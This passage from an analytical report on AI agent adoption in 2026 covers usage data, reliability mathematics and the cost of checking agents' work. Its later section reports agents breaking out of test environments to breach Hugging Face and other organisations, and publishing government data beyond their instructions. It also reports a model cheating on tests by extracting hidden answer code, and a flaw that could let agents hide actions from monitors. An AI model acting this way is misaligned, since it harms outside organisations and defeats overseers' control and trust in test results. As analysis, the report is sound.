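The staff figures fit well-judged caution at least as well as they fit an overhang. People intervened less as Claude succeeded more, as sensible supervisors would. Turn length may have grown steadily because users need weeks of practice to find out what a new model can do, and they find out at different times. A sudden improvement in the model would then show up as a gradual change in behaviour. In that case, there would be an overhang after each release, but it would shrink as people learned.

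The reasons for stopping also suggest that people still contribute to the work. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to get passwords or access. A more capable model could avoid some of the corrections, but the customer would still have to say which of two reasonable designs they prefer. Only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, which a looser setting would remove.

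Success rates are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, only 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge ended in verified success, compared with 15% for novices. Verification required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation, and many users must have got what they wanted and left without saying so. By the looser standard of at least partial success, the rates were 91% to 92% and 77%. The true rate of full success lies somewhere between the two measures. A person was steering in these sessions, so a firm that removed the person would have no reason to expect the same results.

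Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions still reached verified success. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of task and similar value, so easier tasks don't fully explain the experts' advantage. The user's knowledge seems to help when the agent goes wrong.

The evidence of an overhang is better for small jobs. Human involvement was highest on the simplest tasks and lowest on the most complex, whereas people following the break-even rule would check most carefully where a failure would do the most harm. People may be supervising trivial edits too much and long, difficult jobs too little. The pattern could also reflect how people work, since someone who asks for a one-line edit is usually at the screen anyway, while approving hundreds of steps in a long job is impractical.

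Anthropic could settle much of this with an experiment that gives a random half of new users a default with fewer checks. It could then compare the two groups' errors, the time they spend on repairs and the number of people who switch the checks back on. Until then, a reasonable guess is that the overhang is real for routine programming, where tests catch most mistakes and old versions of a file are easy to restore. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

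### Shopping, rides and meals

When personal agents spend money, the businesses they pay should have a record of it. HUMAN Security, which sells tools for identifying agents and bots, counts the requests agents make, such as page loads and searches, on the websites and apps it protects. Search Engine Journal reports that in October 2026, 85% of these requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages, down from 2.4% in September.

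Requests to checkout pages roughly doubled between the two months, even though their share of agent requests fell, because total agent requests grew about 2.6 times (2.6 × 1.9 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.1). The low share is only weak evidence that agents rarely buy things. An agent that opened 50 pages to compare kettles and paid for one on the last page would send only 2% of its requests to checkout. People who shop online also look at far more pages than they pay on. HUMAN's figures can't show how often agents buy things, because an agent can reach a checkout page without placing an order.

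In the busiest week of October 2026, around Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). People and agents together made about 320 million bookings and orders that week, so agents accounted for about 1.6 in every million. Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026) reports that Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, gave the booking and order counts on a call with analysts about the third-quarter results. The weekly total is plausible, since Uber had 4,061 million trips and orders in that quarter, or about 312 million a week.

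DoorDash and Airbnb said much the same. In TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, puts agent orders at several hundred, while the company delivers billions of orders a year. Airbnb's Brian Chesky called the share of bookings made through agents negligible. Uber's 320 million transactions include food orders, although TechRadar describes them all as car rides.

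These companies may have some reason to play agents down, because they can show advertisements and suggest extras to customers who open their apps. But they were also speaking to investors, who would want to know about a real change in how customers order. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called it a very early phase and said he expects agents to bring additional demand.

The count may miss some agents. Meta says that browsing by its Muse agent will appear to websites as the user's own activity, and by 10 November half of Muse's requests on one security company's network carried no identifying signature. If Uber recognises only agent bookings that come through an official connection, it could count others as human. But even if the count missed 999 of every 1,000 agent bookings, the true share would be below 0.2%.

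A better explanation is that the products were new. At Halloween, Muse was less than two months old and dots had been out for about a month. But Meta had already reported more than 10 million Muse users, and if 1% of them had each used it to book one Uber ride that week, Uber would have received 100,000 bookings. Some users may not have been able to do this, since Expansión found no public confirmation that people in Mexico could order an Uber through the main assistants. Some other companies, such as United Airlines, forbid agents to book at all.

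Most people probably had no reason to use an agent. Booking a ride in the Uber app takes about 50 seconds, and repeating a favourite meal order takes about 90. Typing the same request to an agent and confirming the price could easily take as long. The competition argument assumes that agents get more done per hour of human attention, but they don't when the task is booking a taxi home. Chesky also thought that people enjoy researching their own trips. Agents are more useful for jobs that take hours and nobody enjoys, such as disputing a hospital bill, but these companies don't sell anything like that.

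Consumer bookings are good evidence that people haven't handed everyday purchases to agents, but they are a poor guide to agent use in office work, because software firms began using agents earlier and for longer jobs.

### Where the five shifts stand

The usage shift is the furthest along. In June 2026, agents generated 63.3% of the text for OpenAI's business accounts and 16.5% for its personal accounts, but the test covers all the text generated by the three largest providers. At those rates, business accounts would have to produce about 72% of the text across OpenAI's own products for agents to reach half overall. That seems unlikely given how many personal users ChatGPT has, although ChatGPT Work and dots have arrived since and should have raised both shares. The calculation leaves out text generated through OpenAI's API, where many customers run their own agents. Agents' share is probably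 higher at Anthropic, because so much of its business is programming, and probably lower at Google. Across the three providers, agents most likely still generated less than half of the text in mid-2026 but could pass half soon. The shift is much further away when measured by number of people.

The approval shift has probably not happened. It would require human involvement in consequential actions to fall to a quarter, far below the 73% Anthropic found across all tool calls. This inference is weak because few of those calls were consequential and the study predates the personal agents launched in the autumn. Within Claude Code, users are clearly moving from approving individual actions to watching the agent work, which still counts as supervision if they really watch.

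There are no spending figures on consolidation, but the usage data contain one small sign of it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions, so people increasingly use a programming tool for other office work. In HUMAN's traffic data, agents from Meta and OpenAI made nearly 90% of requests in October, while the share of Perplexity's Comet fell from 41% in August to 3.6%. This shows that a few large companies are taking over the market for consumer agents, but not that their customers have cancelled specialised services.

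Agents with standing goals would appear mainly in the activity that these studies exclude. OpenAI's figures for running time leave out batch scripts, and Anthropic's June study leaves out non-interactive use of Claude Code, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of the total. The API sample includes some possible examples, such as agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit with little apparent human direction, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Such systems exist, but it would be surprising if one firm in ten had kept one running for 90 days. Even at OpenAI, the median employee used agents for only part of the day.

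The data show no evidence of displacement. The firms that use agents most generate far more text than typical firms, but OpenAI has not shown that they are winning customers from anyone. Market shares would have to shift before displacement occurred, and token counts don't measure market share.

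## Why reliability limits unsupervised work

Anthropic believes there is a deployment overhang, meaning that users could safely leave agents alone more often than they do. Whether this is safe depends on how often an agent gets a whole job right without correction. Even a very small error rate matters, because a long job gives an agent many chances to fail.

If each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the job, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for one that is 99.9% reliable. Someone watching a few steps couldn't tell the two agents apart, but only the more reliable one might be worth leaving unsupervised overnight.

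The formula is too pessimistic when agents repair their own mistakes. A coding agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and tries again. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, which raises its success rate on the 100-step job from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes much of the recent growth in agents' abilities to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

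The formula overestimates success when mistakes go unseen. An agent that enters the wrong exchange rate in a spreadsheet gets no error message, and every later figure depends on that rate. If the 99% success rate came from tests that miss half of all mistakes, the true rate is 98%, and the 100-step job succeeds only 13% of the time.

A model's mistakes can also be correlated, which makes remedies such as retrying less effective. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, three attempts produce at least one success on only about 63% of tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. Even then, somebody has to recognise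 which attempt worked.

A second copy of the model can miss the first copy's mistakes when it reviews the work, because both copies have the same gaps in knowledge. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

Dividing a job among agents causes additional failures. Bhati cites CooperBench, a set of over 600 collaborative coding tasks from Stanford and SAP Labs. On average, cooperating agents were about 30% less successful than single agents that did both parts. They communicated poorly, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. Such failures support Ngo's argument that one system should do a whole job, and they are a problem for any ecosystem in which services pass unfinished work to one another.

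### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, which avoids having to define a step. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits an S-shaped curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers.

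*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The latest estimates are much less certain than the early ones, because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and few of its tasks are long enough. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

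Cheating makes a model's horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) reports that the estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours if such attempts are scored as failures to over 270 hours if they are scored as successes. METR doesn't trust any of these estimates. The lower one is more relevant to a firm, because work that passes a test without doing the job is of no use to it.

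METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The 20 November update to its wider measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker on tasks that required judgement. For example, when METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

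### From 50% reliability to 99%

Few firms would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into one for any other success rate. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material. With H as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

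success = 2^(−t/H).

An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for t gives the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate p:

t = H × log₂(1/p).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 H and the 99% horizon 0.0145 H, about one-seventieth of the headline figure.

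METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, so the first prediction is easy to check. Ord gives the values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists those for o3 and GPT-5. The first four rows use METR's original set of tasks. Figures for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon range from 3 hours 6 minutes to 4 hours. The higher figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), in which the commentator Ramez Naam reads it from METR's chart.

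| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (Ord's model predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 3 to 4 h | at most 0.19 to 0.25 |

All five ratios are below 0.32, so these models fail short tasks more often than their 50% horizons suggest. At a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks. It completed about 80%, so it failed roughly three times as often as predicted. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview would have had an 80% horizon of at least five hours.

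Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. It adds one number, k, to the formula:

success = 2^(−(t/H)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 H, close to the middle of the ratios in the table. The agent also does better on very long tasks than it would with k at 1, completing 35% rather than 25% of those twice as long as H.

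A falling failure rate has two possible explanations, with different consequences for unsupervised work. Agents may fail mostly at the start, for example by misreading the instructions, so that one still on course after an hour has probably understood the job. Or there may be some tasks that the model can nearly always do and others that it can't do, however short they are. Averaging the two kinds gives a curve that falls slowly even if the failure rate within each task is constant. GPT-5 always passed a third of tasks and always failed another third, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a firm could find out which jobs an agent reliably gets right and let it do those unsupervised.

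Measuring an agent's reliability takes a lot of data, however. An agent with a true success rate of 61% has about a 5% chance of passing all six attempts that METR gives it at a task. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a firm needs about 300 successes in a row. An insurer that handles thousands of similar claims can collect that evidence in days, but an architect who designs six buildings a year would need 50 years.

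METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Estimates therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's original formula gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while Hamilton's curve, with k at 0.6, gives about 50 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, by Ord's comparison, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, or roughly a quarter of an hour. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve as an explanation of how agents fail, but considers the true 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

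Under any of these curves, a model that can often do two days of work can do only minutes of work with 99% reliability. This limit rises as models improve. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects higher reliability levels to follow the same trend. If they do, the 99% horizon will trail the 50% horizon by about six doublings under Ord's original formula, and by about ten when k is 0.6.

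People also fail more often on longer tasks. Hamilton's estimate of k for the humans in METR's data is 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than that of an agent with the same 50% horizon. This may be because people are better at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would make it fall slowly even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

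### Success rates inside AI companies

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. OpenAI has measured its agents on requests from its own researchers, and its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates the share of tasks that the agents completed on their own.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
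| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures also test Ord's models on work that wasn't designed as a benchmark. The second row covers tasks about twice as long as the first. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean 21% on the longer ones. With k at 0.6, the prediction is 31%, which is much closer to the actual 35%. For March, the two predictions are 5% and 11%, and the actual figure was 13%. The failure rate seems to fall with length in real research work too, although researchers may avoid delegating long tasks that look hopeless.

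That choice also affects the trend. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The success rate will rise without any change in the model if researchers learn which requests work, and it will fall if they give a better model harder jobs.

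Success varied more by type of work than by length. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In unsupervised use, this kind of failure is worse than having an agent stop and report that it is stuck.

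In OpenAI's earlier figures, which cover January to July, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). So the agents' success rate without help on these tasks was less than half their rate with it. A researcher at her desk may barely notice a two-minute correction, but if she has gone home, the same problem ends the job or sends it in the wrong direction until morning.

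Naam used the data from OpenAI and similar figures from Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives an estimate 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Part of that gap comes from how the two sources measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows it could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. The rest of the comparison relies on a general capability index to predict horizons METR has not measured. Naam has good evidence that agents are less reliable at real work than on the benchmark, but his estimate of how much less is rough.

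Coding agents show a similar pattern outside the companies that make them. Bhati summarises a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version users saved. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of turns. Some of the discarded code was probably sound but no longer wanted. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming jobs, no system in the initial study succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts.

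### The cost of checking

A firm can use an unreliable agent profitably if it can cheaply tell good work from bad. Suppose a job takes a person D hours, the agent succeeds with probability s, and checking the result takes v hours. If the person has to do the job from scratch after each failure, delegating takes v + (1 − s) × D hours on average. This is less than D only when

v < s × D.

At a success rate of 46%, delegating a three-hour job saves time only if checking it takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. At 90%, the limit rises to 2 hours 42 minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the work, delegation saves time only if the firm stops checking, however good the agent is. The break-even rule used earlier then determines whether skipping the check is worthwhile.

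A result is quick to check when it contains everything needed to verify it. A sudoku takes an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other results contain little evidence that they are correct. If an agent reports that no court has ever ruled on a certain clause, a lawyer can confirm it only by repeating the search. A summary of 300 interviews may read well but leave out the most important complaint, and a reviewer will discover the omission only by reading the interviews.

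Programming has better checks than most work, but review still takes a lot of time. At Google, according to Bhati, a programmer spends about 60 minutes on a typical change between sending it for review and submitting it. Agents that write more code create more of this work. Bhati cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers using GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Autonomous agents raised the number of saved changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the human and organisational stages between writing code and shipping it, though weak demand for additional releases could also explain some of it.

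In an older trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be faster. Three larger experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26% increase in completed tasks. The tools have improved greatly since METR's trial, but the programmers' mistaken expectation still matters, because a firm that relies on its staff's impressions can misjudge whether an agent is saving time.

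Automatic checks can make an unreliable system useful. Bhati describes TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta that writes tests for existing software. In one evaluation on Instagram's code, 75% of its tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and only 25% increased code coverage. Software discarded the failures before any engineer saw them, and across the company engineers accepted 73% of the remaining tests. Without this filter, engineers would have spent most of their review time rejecting bad tests. Filtering takes almost no resources, so the tool can fail most of the time and still be worth using.

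The filter works well only if its criteria are sound. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. It found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Agents can also learn to satisfy a test without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. On SWE-Marathon, 13.8% of attempts included this kind of behaviour. A firm that replaces its reviewers with automatic tests therefore needs a way to detect agents that game them, especially as agents get better at finding loopholes.

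### Why software went first

Programmers can easily test code and restore old versions of a file, so many of a coding agent's mistakes do little harm. Easy testing also makes the agents more reliable. They can run the tests themselves and repair mistakes before anyone sees them, and developers can use automatic tests to train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that pass without a person having to read them.

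Wang and colleagues matched 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations and found that most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields accounted for only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. They think benchmark designers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers easy to verify. A model may be better at legal work than anyone has measured, but a programming score isn't enough evidence for a law firm to leave it unsupervised.

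METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurement to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

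In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of ordinary office work. But his conclusion is too strong, because success on real research tasks at OpenAI also rose quickly in 2026, though from a much lower level.

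Other fields lack, to varying degrees, the features that help in software. Bookkeeping has some of them, because accounts must balance and an accountant can reverse a wrong entry, but the accounts still balance when a payment is in the wrong category. In customer support, a company may learn of a wrong answer within a day if the customer complains. A hiring decision may take a year to evaluate, and the firm never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. A doctor can change a treatment that isn't working, but the delay may already have harmed the patient.

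Firms can add some of these features themselves. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour while other software checks for unusual ones, and a publisher could have an agent edit a copy of its website and release the changes each evening. These arrangements make mistakes easier to reverse, so firms can leave more work unsupervised without a better model. They work poorly in negotiation, where the other side may accept a bad offer as soon as it arrives.

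## Unauthorised actions by agents and the restraint that followed

An agent can complete its task but exceed its authority, for example by booking the right hotel with a colleague's credit card without permission. A success rate counts booking the wrong hotel as a failure but not this unauthorised payment, so agents can become more reliable without becoming safer to leave alone.

One of the two problems can get worse as the other improves, because persistence helps an agent both finish a difficult job and get around a restriction. OpenAI observed this in a model that could work towards a goal for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside those limits.

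Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary failure costs $100 and that one job in 10,000 includes an unauthorised action that costs $100,000. At 95% success, failures cost an average of $5 per job and unauthorised actions cost $10. A better model succeeds 99% of the time but takes unauthorised actions twice as often. Failures now cost $1 per job and unauthorised actions $20. The total rises from $15 to $21, so a firm has more reason to supervise the better model.

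It is also hard to show that an agent rarely exceeds its authority. Showing that it does so on fewer than one job in 10,000 takes about 30,000 jobs without a violation, 100 times as many as showing a rate below 1%, and someone has to notice any violation that occurs. The victim may be an organisation that never chose to use the agent. Such an organisation gains nothing from the agent's high success rate and may refuse to deal with agents at all.

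### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and it attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model.

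OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI later described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

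Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was set up wrongly. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misalignment this severe.

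Agents also reached government websites. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) mentions unauthorised access to a public government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. The agents disclosed nothing private, but a firm with trade secrets would still worry about an agent that publishes information without being asked.

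By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Calculating a rate would require knowing how many jobs the agents did. The best documented breaches happened in security tests with safeguards removed, so they are poor evidence of how often Codex or a dot acts without authorisation when working for a paying customer.

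The evidence about customers' own agents is weaker. Axios reported in October that some agents with bank customers' passwords had appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

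### How long the developers paused

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the July incidents, and OpenAI stopped again in September.

| Measure | When it began or became public | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | Until 28 August |
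| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments | After the July incidents | Several weeks; some were still paused on 1 September |
| OpenAI's pause of training for its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Cancelled a public release planned for October |

Forlini (2026) reported the first pause in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring, and described the result as a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted. Some other work took longer to resume because OpenAI first had to move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

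Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. It kept the riskier training environments closed for longer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

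OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October.

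OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

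GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model being shelved for exceeding its authority rather than for performing poorly. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A more capable model is no use to customers if they can't trust it to leave other people's systems alone. OpenAI still launched dots, which run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the day after the report and two days before it resumed training.

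Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Of these three measures, Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators may find reasons to slow development, but letting them in does not by itself slow it.

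### Companies that keep outside agents out

Organisations have also restricted the agents that deal with them, sometimes for commercial reasons. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that Charles Schwab and Citigroup described similar blocks within days. All three still allow, or are building, connections that let software read account data but not move money.

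Security is a good reason for these blocks. A bank can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, and the agent can do anything with the account that the customer can. But banks could also lose money if agents moved customers' deposits to accounts that pay more interest. A household with $10,000 in a current account paying 0.1% earns $10 a year, but would earn $330 in an account paying 3.3%. One estimate puts the possible cost to American banks at $47 billion a year.

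JPMorgan blocks outside agents from customer accounts, but it uses agents internally and is testing its own tool for moving a customer's cash to where it earns more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Few customers seem to have noticed the restrictions so far, since Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week.

From 24 November, Wells Fargo instead lets customers use agents at their own risk and treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's new customer agreement has a similar clause from January 2027. Such terms give customers a strong reason to approve payments themselves, because they may have to bear the loss if an agent oversteps. Since August, customers of the German bank Scalable Capital have been able to place trades through ChatGPT or Claude, but they must approve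 each trade, and the assistant can't make payments or withdrawals.

United Airlines announced a ban on unauthorised personal agents on 11 November, covering both its own platforms and bookings through travel agencies. United cited the risks of password sharing and unintended purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave a commercial reason, that he didn't want to create "another middleman". Southwest Airlines, by contrast, lets people search its flights through ChatGPT. Among retailers, Amazon has blocked Muse while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

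Press reports also describe bans on AI tools at Alibaba and in Sweden's government, but these have little to do with agents acting without supervision. Alibaba told employees to stop using Claude Code after developers found that it contained code to identify users linked to China, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. Employees were to use Alibaba's own coding product instead. Sweden's Government Offices blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers from 26 October because there was no approved data protection agreement. Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers* adds that staff can still use Microsoft Copilot, and some can use ChatGPT and Claude through a controlled platform.

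Alibaba restricts outside agents on its shopping site Taobao. Taobao is one of 151 apps that do not let ByteDance's phone assistant operate them, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). But shoppers can complete a whole Taobao purchase through Alibaba's own assistant, Qwen, as Inside Retail's *Taobao’s Double 11 reset* reports.

If this pattern spreads, people will use one agent at their bank and another at each shop, which would slow consolidation. It would do less to slow the shift away from user approval, since a bank could eventually let its own agent move money without asking the customer.

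### Rules on unsupervised action

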